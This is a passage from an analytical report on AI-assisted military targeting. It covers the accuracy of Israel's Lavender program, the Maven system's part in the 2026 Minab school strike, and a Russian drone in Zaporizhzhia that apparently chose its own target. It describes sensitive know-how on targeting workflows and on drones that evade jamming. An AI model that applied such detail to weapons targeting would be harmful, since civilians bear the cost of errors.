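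For a list with the same 18,000 militants to be 90 per cent correct, the test could wrongly flag only 2,000 of the other 980,000 people, or one in 490. Such a test would be much harder to build. The officers say Lavender achieved this level of precision, the statistical term for the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged. Staff drew their sample from people the program had already marked and found that nine in ten were affiliated with Hamas. Critics should therefore not use the invented example to claim that Lavender's list consisted mostly of civilians. The example does show why a commander who hears "90 per cent" needs to ask what the figure measures.

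### Estimating who was in the house

Even when the software marked the right person, other people could be in the house. In the later part of the Lavender report, which Green Social Thought republished, officers said that intelligence staff in earlier wars spent a long time finding out how many. After 7 October, they said, a program estimated the number by taking how many people had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the estimate.

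Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong about every house, because families tend to leave together. If half the houses are empty and the other half still hold ten people each, the program will estimate five for each house, and under a limit of five, officers may bomb any of them. The estimate will also tend to be too low for the houses that officers are about to attack, because when "Where's Daddy?" has just signalled that a man is at home, his family has probably not left either. Displaced relatives staying in the house make the undercount larger. One officer recalled a strike on a house where several families were hiding together without the army's knowledge.

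The alert could also be out of date. In one case, an officer said, the target was at home at 8 p.m., but by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Others said they sometimes checked the location again and sometimes did not bother if the target had been there within the last few hours.

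### How many of the dead were civilians

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, published figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 people whom Israel considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians in its count, put the death toll at that time at 53,000. If those 8,900 people were the only fighters killed, 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The figure is 86 per cent if only the certain deaths are included.

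Intelligence sources told the reporters that the database missed fighters whom Israel could not identify by name, as well as people who fought without belonging to either group. Counting them would lower the civilian share, but counting deaths missing from the ministry's total could raise it. Civilians would make up only half of the 53,000 dead if the database had missed 17,600 fighters, about twice as many as it recorded. The military did not dispute the findings at first. Three weeks later it told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, but did not provide corrected ones.

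Israel's own public estimates are lower but still leave civilians in the majority. In January 2026, All Israel News' *Gaza death toll* gave an Israeli estimate of about 25,000 Hamas fighters among the dead, at a time when the health ministry counted 71,667 deaths. That would make about 65 per cent of them civilians. Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* cited an earlier claim of at least 22,000 fighters, which works out at about 2.3 civilians for each fighter. (The newspaper wrote "over three", apparently because it divided all the dead by the number of fighters.)

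Even the total death toll is in dispute. Reuters (2026), citing Israeli media, reported that the military had accepted a toll of around 70,000 after years of casting doubt on the Gaza health ministry's numbers. A military spokesman replied that such reports "do not reflect official data", as quoted in The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*.

Reuters' *Gaza Deaths in War’s First 15 Months Higher Than Reported, Study Says* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 households that did not rely on the ministry. It estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, when officials had announced 49,000. Women, children and elderly people made up 56.2 per cent of the deaths. This figure differs from the civilian share, because many of the men were civilians too and some of the older boys may have fought. But it is hard to reconcile with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's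 claim in 2024 that Israel had killed about one civilian for every fighter. Even if every man of working age had been a fighter, that ratio would require some of the women, children or elderly people to have been fighters too.

Estimates of the civilian share of deaths vary widely for later periods. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) bases its figure on data from the conflict monitor ACLED for the offensive that began in March 2025. The killing slowed after the October 2025 ceasefire, and AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 more deaths by June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* says that at least half of those killed in this period were probably combatants.

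None of these figures can measure Lavender's accuracy, because they include people killed by artillery, by ground troops and in strikes that did not involve software. The civilian share can also be high when every target is correctly identified as a militant. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If Lavender had identified him correctly and the bomb had killed everyone in the house, 91 per cent of the dead would still have been civilians.

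### What the software did and what commanders chose

In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and analysts built each case by hand. After 7 October, they said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. Analysts could investigate a few dozen people individually but not tens of thousands, so by their account the army turned to automation to carry out the new policy.

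The army also chose to attack people at home. The officers said that it preferred this because a house was easy to link to a name, and that in most cases no military activity was taking place there. Israel had bombed family homes before it had the Gospel, and in the 2014 war such attacks killed 606 Palestinians, about a quarter of the civilian dead. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were too expensive to use on them. Commanders also set the limits on civilian deaths. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said that he usually allowed no civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander.

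Without software, a policy of bombing tens of thousands of junior militants in their homes would soon have stalled for lack of names and addresses. The programs removed a limit that had slowed earlier campaigns, and commanders did not set another. "They really shouted at us", B. said of the pressure for more targets. When the number of strikes fell, another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later called this a serious decision and said that nobody at a high level made such decisions. Unit 8200's commander sent his staff a daily graph of militants killed, and three of +972's sources said he presented it as a measure of success.

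Some errors came from the software itself, which wrongly marked people who shared a militant's name and nickname or had inherited his phone. Even these errors depended partly on people, who picked the training data, set the threshold and decided that nobody needed to look at the evidence behind a mark.

B. made the best case for using Lavender. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving analysts would have made more mistakes, but nobody has published an error rate for the old manual method to compare with Lavender's. His point supports letting a program rank the names, but it doesn't justify spending only 20 seconds on each one afterwards.

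After a strike on a person, army intelligence staff in earlier wars checked whether he was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said that the army dropped these checks for junior militants marked by software, to save time. The army had trusted Lavender because of a sample of several hundred people, but it then stopped collecting the information that could have shown whether the error rate was still 10 per cent.

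## The Maven system and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 26 teachers and seven parents. Other reports put it closer to 200. The research group Airwars spent months collecting the names and ages of the dead from public sources (Airwars, 2026, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

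American planners had prepared their target lists with the Maven Smart System, which is decision-support software. The mistake at Minab seems to have been in the military's own records years before anyone loaded them into Maven, and neither the software nor its users caught it. This differs from the errors that Israeli officers attributed to Lavender, which began when the program marked the wrong man.

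### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which specialises in combining data, became the main contractor. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a map-based screen that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The explainer relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources.

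Image-recognition models search the incoming pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. On the same screen, the user can then compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, send the order and watch the result. A large language model answers questions about the data and suggests courses of action. According to press reports, Anthropic's Claude did this work during the war in Iran.

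Maven has a part in nearly every step from finding a target to assessing the strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, it sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Lawyers and commanders still examine targets, and a person still makes the decision. The Tomahawks that hit the school were not autonomous weapons either, because they flew to a place that people had chosen. But if the reviewers all work from the file Maven shows them, a wrong entry can pass through several reviews without anyone comparing it with the building.

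Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, a target that took an hour got less than two minutes of analysis. If software gathered the data instantly, a headquarters could use the other 58 minutes to study that target more closely or to process more than 30 others. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". That could be true even if the headquarters chose more targets, since each would get as much analysis as before. However, analysts who collect images and reports by hand also see them along the way, and may notice signs that a site is a school, such as a football pitch.

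### A thousand decisions an hour

Articles about Maven often mention a rate of 1,000 decisions an hour. The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises. Her study, as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, describes helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour" as the "ultimate goal".

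So the number was a goal. It includes decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike, since Probasco writes of "choosing and dismissing targets". An army that examined 1,000 candidates in an hour and rejected 950 would meet the goal.

She measured what the corps had actually achieved by staff size instead. In exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that had handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 staff. The published comparison does not include how many targets either cell handled in an hour or how many each got wrong. If 20 people did make 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of working time. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander sharing that time equally would have 24 seconds each, close to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on a name from Lavender.

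An officer told C4ISRNET that a "target pass" now takes less than a minute. He seems to have meant handing a target from one part of the force to another, which is a different task from checking what the target is.

The only large public figure from combat comes from the war in Iran, where American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but doesn't name the earlier campaign it used for comparison. The strike rate is also a poor measure of review time, because staff can prepare targets long before a war. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike gave a more useful detail to Bloomberg News, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times. They said that preparing lists of proposed targets, including judging how each fits the operation's aims, had taken hours in past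 conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

### How the school stayed on the target list

These officials are the main source for what went wrong, and none of them agreed to be named. More than two dozen other people gave Bloomberg background information, also anonymously. Hindustan Times and other outlets repeated Bloomberg's account, so their reports are not separate confirmation.

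The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the compound. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

Some American analysts noticed the changes at the site. According to the officials, one of them recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Nobody corrected the entry in the main database, which continued to describe the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

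In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. The site in Minab went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Centcom officers had generated the coordinates from outdated defence intelligence, according to an early finding of the military investigation reported in Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026).

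By then Centcom had almost nobody whose main job was to look for civilians. The Biden administration had built up teams to do this across the Pentagon after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Congress had also created an office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back soon after he took office in 2025, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts reduced staff across several teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

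The cuts only partly explain why the remaining specialist did not look at Minab. The officials said commanders had also decided not to involve the civilian-harm staff in planning. Review by these staff had become routine but was not compulsory.

### The checks that could have caught it

Centcom also seems to have been warned about its records in general. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. These sources are also anonymous, and some may be the same people who spoke to Bloomberg.

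| Check | What reportedly happened | Basis | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the main database | An analyst's note from 2019 stayed in a separate system | Unnamed officials | Yes, if somebody had copied it across |
| Verify old files again before the war | Senior officers bypassed the warnings | Three unnamed sources | Very probably, with a recent image |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | Nobody on the team looked at the site | Unnamed officials | Probably, but the officials were unsure |
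| Warning from Maven | Some staff expected one and none came | Unnamed officials | Only if Maven had a function for it |
| Review by lawyers and commanders | The site passed through the usual stages | Unnamed officials and doctrine | Unlikely, if the file called it a Guard facility |

Checking the old files against recent satellite images was the best remaining chance to catch the error. Correcting the database in 2019 would have been better, but by 2026 that depended on somebody finding a forgotten note. Somebody looking at a new image could have seen the walls and the playground without knowing about the note. This check would also have come before the lawyers' review and given them a correct description to judge.

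Time was short, but there was probably enough to compare each target's file with a recent image. If each comparison took an analyst ten minutes, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. They could have done it faster by starting with buildings whose files were more than a few years old. Imagery analysts have other work, and some sites would take much longer, but this estimate suggests that an overnight delay could have allowed a basic check of the whole list.

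The civilian-harm team could not have done the same on its own in that time. Ten people splitting 1,000 targets over one 12-hour shift would have had 7.2 minutes for each, and one person working alone would have had 43 seconds. The team would have had to choose which targets to examine. A building whose outer walls had changed since its last proper assessment would have been a sensible choice, but the team would have needed to be told about the change.

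### Maven, Palantir and the people who used them

The officials who described the investigation said that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent information about a target. It's not clear why they expected this. Their mistake went beyond ordinary automation bias, because they apparently relied on a check that Maven was not making and took the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was current and consistent.

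Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault, according to the article in the Los Angeles Times. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Palantir has people inside Centcom's headquarters who keep the software running, so it should have been easy to ask them what Maven did and did not check.

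*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary by three researchers at the London think tank RUSI, makes a similar argument. They argue that if faulty historical data caused the strike, it was a "human – not machine – error" that came from a lack of diligence, and that the cuts to civilian-harm staff probably made it worse. They think AI tools were almost certainly used at some stage in preparing the strike, but that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for it.

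Palantir has a financial interest in defending Maven, since its contract ceiling for the work was more than $1 billion by May 2025. Officers who failed to check a file may prefer to blame the software or the staff cuts. For now, the evidence favours RUSI's account of how the mistake originated. Nobody has claimed that Maven misread an image or invented a military facility. People let the entry go out of date, and it was also their job to notice. The US military made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases had not recorded that the embassy had moved.

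The software may still have made the mistake harder to catch. When preparing a target list took hours, someone had to handle each file, and it would have been more natural to ask how old the information was. Maven reportedly removed much of that handling, and commanders used the time saved to make the opening attack larger. Maven also showed old and new information on one screen, where an entry from before 2017 may look as current as drone video from the same morning. It is fair to call this human error if that includes the error of the people who decided to use a fast system without finding out which checks it had replaced.

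After the strike, Palantir added a function that searches the intelligence behind a proposed target for reasons to reject it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The addition is sensible and suggests that the warning some users had expected was technically possible, but it does not prove that Palantir had promised such a warning before the strike.

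The new function will miss an analyst's doubts if they are stored in a system that Maven cannot access, unless a recent image shows the same problem. The 2019 note was similarly stored in a system that the main database could not access. Nobody has published how many bad targets the function misses. Users now have more reason to treat the absence of a warning from Maven as approval, which makes an unknown miss rate more dangerous. A commander could measure the miss rate by putting known past errors into practice lists and counting how many the function finds.

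### The UN mission and the American reply

The UN Human Rights Council set up its Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022. In its September 2026 report, the mission accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their repression of protests and also examined two American strikes. In the Minab case, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed civilians or damaged civilian property. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal court would need to convict, and the report is not binding.

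The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the Guard compound next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". This is a fair summary if it means that the missiles hit the building their planners had aimed at. The mission accused the US of recklessness, but did not find that the planners knew the building was a school and wanted to kill children. As quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission says that the US directed the strikes at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It also found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything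 feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

The mission said that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. This differs from the accounts from Washington, in which Bloomberg's sources described an outdated entry for a facility. Both could be true if planners had an old label for the building and a new tip about a visitor. But the two errors call for different remedies, because correcting the database would not necessarily have stopped an attack on a person believed to be inside.

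Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes and called it a clearly identifiable civilian object. A missile base next door would have been a lawful target, but that would not make a separate school one. To strike the base lawfully, planners would still have had to estimate the danger to the children on the other side of the wall.

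The American reply did not address this evidence. A White House spokesperson said that the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the US had withdrawn from the council over what it called anti-American and antisemitic bias. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, and President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. These denials of intent do not answer the mission's accusation that the US had failed to check the target.

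The other strike the mission examined hit a sports complex and nearby homes in Lamerd on the same day. The mission counted 22 civilians killed. Centcom denies striking the city.

### Haste of the attacker's own making

The administration chose to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, which left it short of time to verify them. The law of war leaves open whether a shortage of time that the attacker created counts among the circumstances that determine what verification was feasible. Whether the US did everything feasible to verify the target in Minab depends partly on the answer.

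Defenders of the attack can point out that the attacker chooses when nearly every offensive begins. If lawyers gave no weight to deadlines that attackers set themselves, they would be treating surprise as though it had no military value. Hitting many targets at once can be an advantage, because a missile battery that survives the first day may fire on the second and kill people. No rule limits how many targets an army may attack in 24 hours, and an army short of analysts is not required to have as many as a richer one.

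However, Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who also set the date and the number of targets. If a large number of targets could reduce this duty, a commander could escape most of it by ordering more strikes than his staff could check. An attacker who lacks the time to verify a target can leave it off the first day's list.

One reasonable test is whether the particular target required speed. Speed matters for a launcher that is about to fire or move, but it mattered much less for a building that had been in the same place for years, especially as planners had time to examine it before the war. A commander believed to be inside would have been a better reason to hurry, because he might leave, but planners would then have needed to check the report of his presence as well as what the building was.

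The staff cuts are harder to excuse. Centcom cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one and did not consult the team about the site. Article 57 does not require such a team, so the government could argue that ordinary targeting staff were enough. That argument seems weak, because it would let an army lower its legal duty by dismissing the people who carried it out.

The number of targets also matters to the mission's finding of recklessness. Suppose each file on a list of 1,000 targets has an independent 1 per cent chance of describing a building that has since become civilian. Many commanders might accept that risk for a single strike, but across the whole list the expected number of wrong strikes is ten, and the chance of at least one is more than 99.99 per cent. A commander who has heard repeated warnings about old files may honestly believe that each target is probably correct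 while knowing that some are almost certainly wrong. That knowledge is a reason to recheck the list, though it is debatable whether it amounts to awareness of a substantial risk at one school.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

The strike on Minab points to speed as a problem, but the American campaigns against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, suggest that it is not the only one. The United States bombed them for about a year from January 2024 under President Biden, and again for less than two months in the spring of 2025 under President Trump.

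Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who tried to impeach Hegseth in November 2026, accused him of directing a campaign in Yemen that killed more than 700 people, nearly a third of them civilians. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* reports the charge and adds that the Pentagon's own 2025 report acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in Yemen. An Iranian newspaper quoting Hegseth's accuser is a poor source for Massie's figures, and neither his figures nor the Pentagon's measure civilian deaths per strike. Comparing the campaign properly with the one in 2024 would require that rate for both, because twice as many strikes made with the same care should kill about twice as many civilians.

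Even if the rate was much higher in 2025, it could explain only part of the increase, because the targets changed as well. In 2024, American and British forces mostly attacked launch sites, radars and weapons stores. In April 2025, the US bombed the fuel port at Ras Isa, and Houthi health officials said dozens of people died. Centcom announced the strike and said it wanted to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. Centcom knew it was attacking a fuel port, so more time to identify the target would not have saved anyone who worked there.

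A change in targets can raise civilian deaths more than hurried checks do, as a hypothetical example shows. If 100 strikes on remote launchers kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, 20 people die. If hurried checks double that rate, 40 die. If the checks stay equally careful but five of the 100 strikes instead hit busy ports or apartment buildings and kill 30 civilians each, 169 die. The cuts to civilian-harm teams also began in 2025, so even an accurate count of the dead would combine the effects of faster strikes, different targets and fewer specialists.

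### The unpublished Pentagon report

A White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report on Minab, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom, whom it has not named. Egypt Independent (2026) reported that, according to members of Congress, he submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since. In May, Cooper said that the inquiry was nearly finished. Bloomberg's sources said in September that it had been almost complete for months.

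In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he delivered the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said that in October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. That same week, Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm.

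On 10 November, the House voted 211 to 204 to send Massie's articles of impeachment to committee, which ended the attempt (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*). By 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not made the causes of the strike public, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic.

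Both houses of Congress have written provisions on the report into their drafts of the annual defence bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That would not make the report public, and the Pentagon could put off the deadline for as long as it said the investigation was unfinished.

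## The Zaporizhzhia drone, which chose its target after the operators' part had ended

On 6 July 2026, four months after missiles hit the school in Minab, Russian operators launched a small drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Planners had chosen the building in Minab from a list, but Ukrainian investigators say the drone's software was meant to choose what to hit once it reached the petrol station. The drone struck a wall on the way and exploded, killing three civilians. If the investigators are right, it was an autonomous weapon, whereas Lavender and Maven only advise the people who order strikes. Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation published seven weeks later, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

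### Why jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. Jammers drown out these signals, and if the pilot loses control before the drone reaches its target, the attack fails. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* put the number of jammers along the front lines in the tens of thousands. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, Ukrainian drones kept losing the signal as they approached their targets, so engineers gave them machine-vision software that could finish the attack.

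Radio transmissions also reveal a drone to detectors, which warn people to take cover. The Molniya, the cheap plywood drone used in Zaporizhzhia, normally depends on a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) describes a version with only a camera and a computer. It has no link to jam and no transmissions to detect, so defenders have to spot it and shoot it down, which they first did over Zaporizhzhia in early July. Autonomy also protects pilots, who have become prime targets.

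A pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, so jamming does not make autonomy inevitable. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies had trouble getting machine learning to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. But the cable limits the drone's range, and every flight still needs a pilot.

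A commander can have good reason to prefer an autonomous drone even if it is much less accurate than a pilot. Suppose a unit launches 100 piloted drones, jamming stops 70 of them, and the pilots hit their targets with 80 per cent of the remaining 30, for 24 hits. An autonomous version immune to jamming would do better with a hit rate of only 25 per cent. The other 75 would miss, and some of them might attack something else. A jammed drone also comes down somewhere, but it does not select another target on the way.

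### Finding the way, finishing the attack and choosing the target

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, distinguishes three jobs that drone software can do: navigating, flying towards a target, and choosing a target. Only choosing a target makes a drone an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, though companies and journalists often call all three jobs autonomous.

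Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that these drones can now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. This helps a drone reach a place but does not determine what it should attack there.

The second job is "last mile" guidance. A pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software steers towards it even if the link then fails. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone from Azhnyuk's company whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. Jamming can't protect a target once the pilot has selected it, but a person has at least looked at the target shortly before impact.

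Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the Ukrainian government on electronic warfare, gave an example of the third job in an interview described in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). An operator can show the drone what a warehouse looks like, send it in some direction and have it attack the first one it detects. The operator does not know which warehouse that will be. If wind pushes the drone off course, it may first reach a different warehouse, which could contain food.

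The Zaporizhzhia drone lies somewhere between the second and third cases. People chose the petrol station and the software chose a particular propane tank there, so who chose the target depends on which of the two counts as the target. Calling the tank the target fits the reported code better, because the drone had learned to recognise a kind of object and could presumably have attacked a similar tank elsewhere if it had strayed. But the operators had narrowed its choice to one address, which gave it much less freedom than Beskrestnov's drone has.

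### What happened on 6 July

Russia had been working towards such an attack for more than a year. *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* (Khomenko, 2025) described the V2U, an earlier drone first seen in strikes near Sumy in February 2025. According to Gwara Media, V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia the same month. On 3 July, Beskrestnov warned that Russia was now using autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers and that a UAV detector "no longer saves you" (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

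Three days later, about six drones flew towards the city without transmitting any radio signals. One was heading for the petrol station. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had been running for cover. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds, according to the Ukrainian site Censor.net.

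Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Her claim does not extend to all autonomous weapons, which include landmines under the ICRC's definition.

### How strong the evidence is

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian outlet, lists the investigators' reasons, which vary considerably in strength.

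| Evidence | What it supports | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no control antennas | Nobody steered them by radio | People had programmed them to fly to fixed coordinates |
| About six drones emitted no radio signals | Nobody steered them by radio during this attack | The same |
| Recovered drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | They could run image-recognition software | The computers only handled navigation |
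| The computers held pictures of the terrain | They navigated by landmarks | None needed, but this has no bearing on who chose the target |
| The code listed kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks | The software chose the final target | The software had this ability but did not use it on 6 July |

Bondar called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. For this particular attack, the code is better evidence, because the module is a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses, while only the code bears directly on the choice of target. But the code could show only what the software had learned to recognise. A record of the flight would be needed to establish what the drone selected in its last seconds, and the published accounts do not mention one. Kramer therefore writes that the target was "most likely" propane tanks.

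It is also unclear how much of this came from the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the chip used in the attack was not encrypted and that they had read it. But the computers his newspaper photographed came from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own and said that it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers offer them widely.

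Apart from Nvidia's confirmation and the reporters' own look at the two drones, nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and experts. They have an interest in alarming Western governments about Russian weapons and the Western electronics inside them. It may also seem suspicious that the computer was left readable, since Euromaidan Press reports that another Molniya carried a charge meant to go off if anyone opened its cover. Careless work on a cheap experimental drone is the more likely explanation, but an independent laboratory would need to examine the module and its code to settle the matter.

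The Russian government does not seem to have responded to the findings. On 1 July, before the attack, the Russian site Life.ru, which receives state funding, presented Beskrestnov's description of a Molniya without an antenna as a success for Russian industry. In September, Lenta.ru repeated his claim that Molniyas find and strike targets autonomously. Neither article adds independent evidence, because both rely on the same Ukrainian adviser.

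Russia was very likely testing drones in Zaporizhzhia that choose their own targets, and the fatal drone was probably one of them.

### People chose the petrol station

Local air defence officials said that Russia had aimed its test drones at petrol station pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. A petrol station can become a military objective if an army fuels its vehicles there, but the attacker has to establish this for the particular station. Software that recognises a propane tank by its appearance can't determine whose vehicles the station serves. If the station was a civilian object, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off, whichever part of it the software would have chosen.

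The three people died because the drone flew into a wall. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that its software mistook them for a target. A drone following fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, and so could a pilot with a poor video feed. The case is therefore weaker evidence about machine judgement than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests. Autonomy may still have contributed, because there was no pilot watching the camera who could have pulled the drone up or steered it away from the people below. The drone could have killed more people if it had worked as intended and blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station.

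A human pilot can refuse to attack, but having one does not guarantee restraint either. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes in which Russian quadcopter drones appeared to deliberately target civilians and civilian objects in two areas in and around Kherson, another Ukrainian city. Videos from the drones show that the operators knew what they were attacking, and apparently they did not want to refuse.

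### From launch to impact

Once operators have launched a drone that has no link to them, they cannot correct a mistake, respond to new information or call off the attack. Any facts the law requires a person to verify must therefore be verified before launch and still be true when the drone arrives. This is hard to ensure for a place that people visit, because someone may arrive after the launch.

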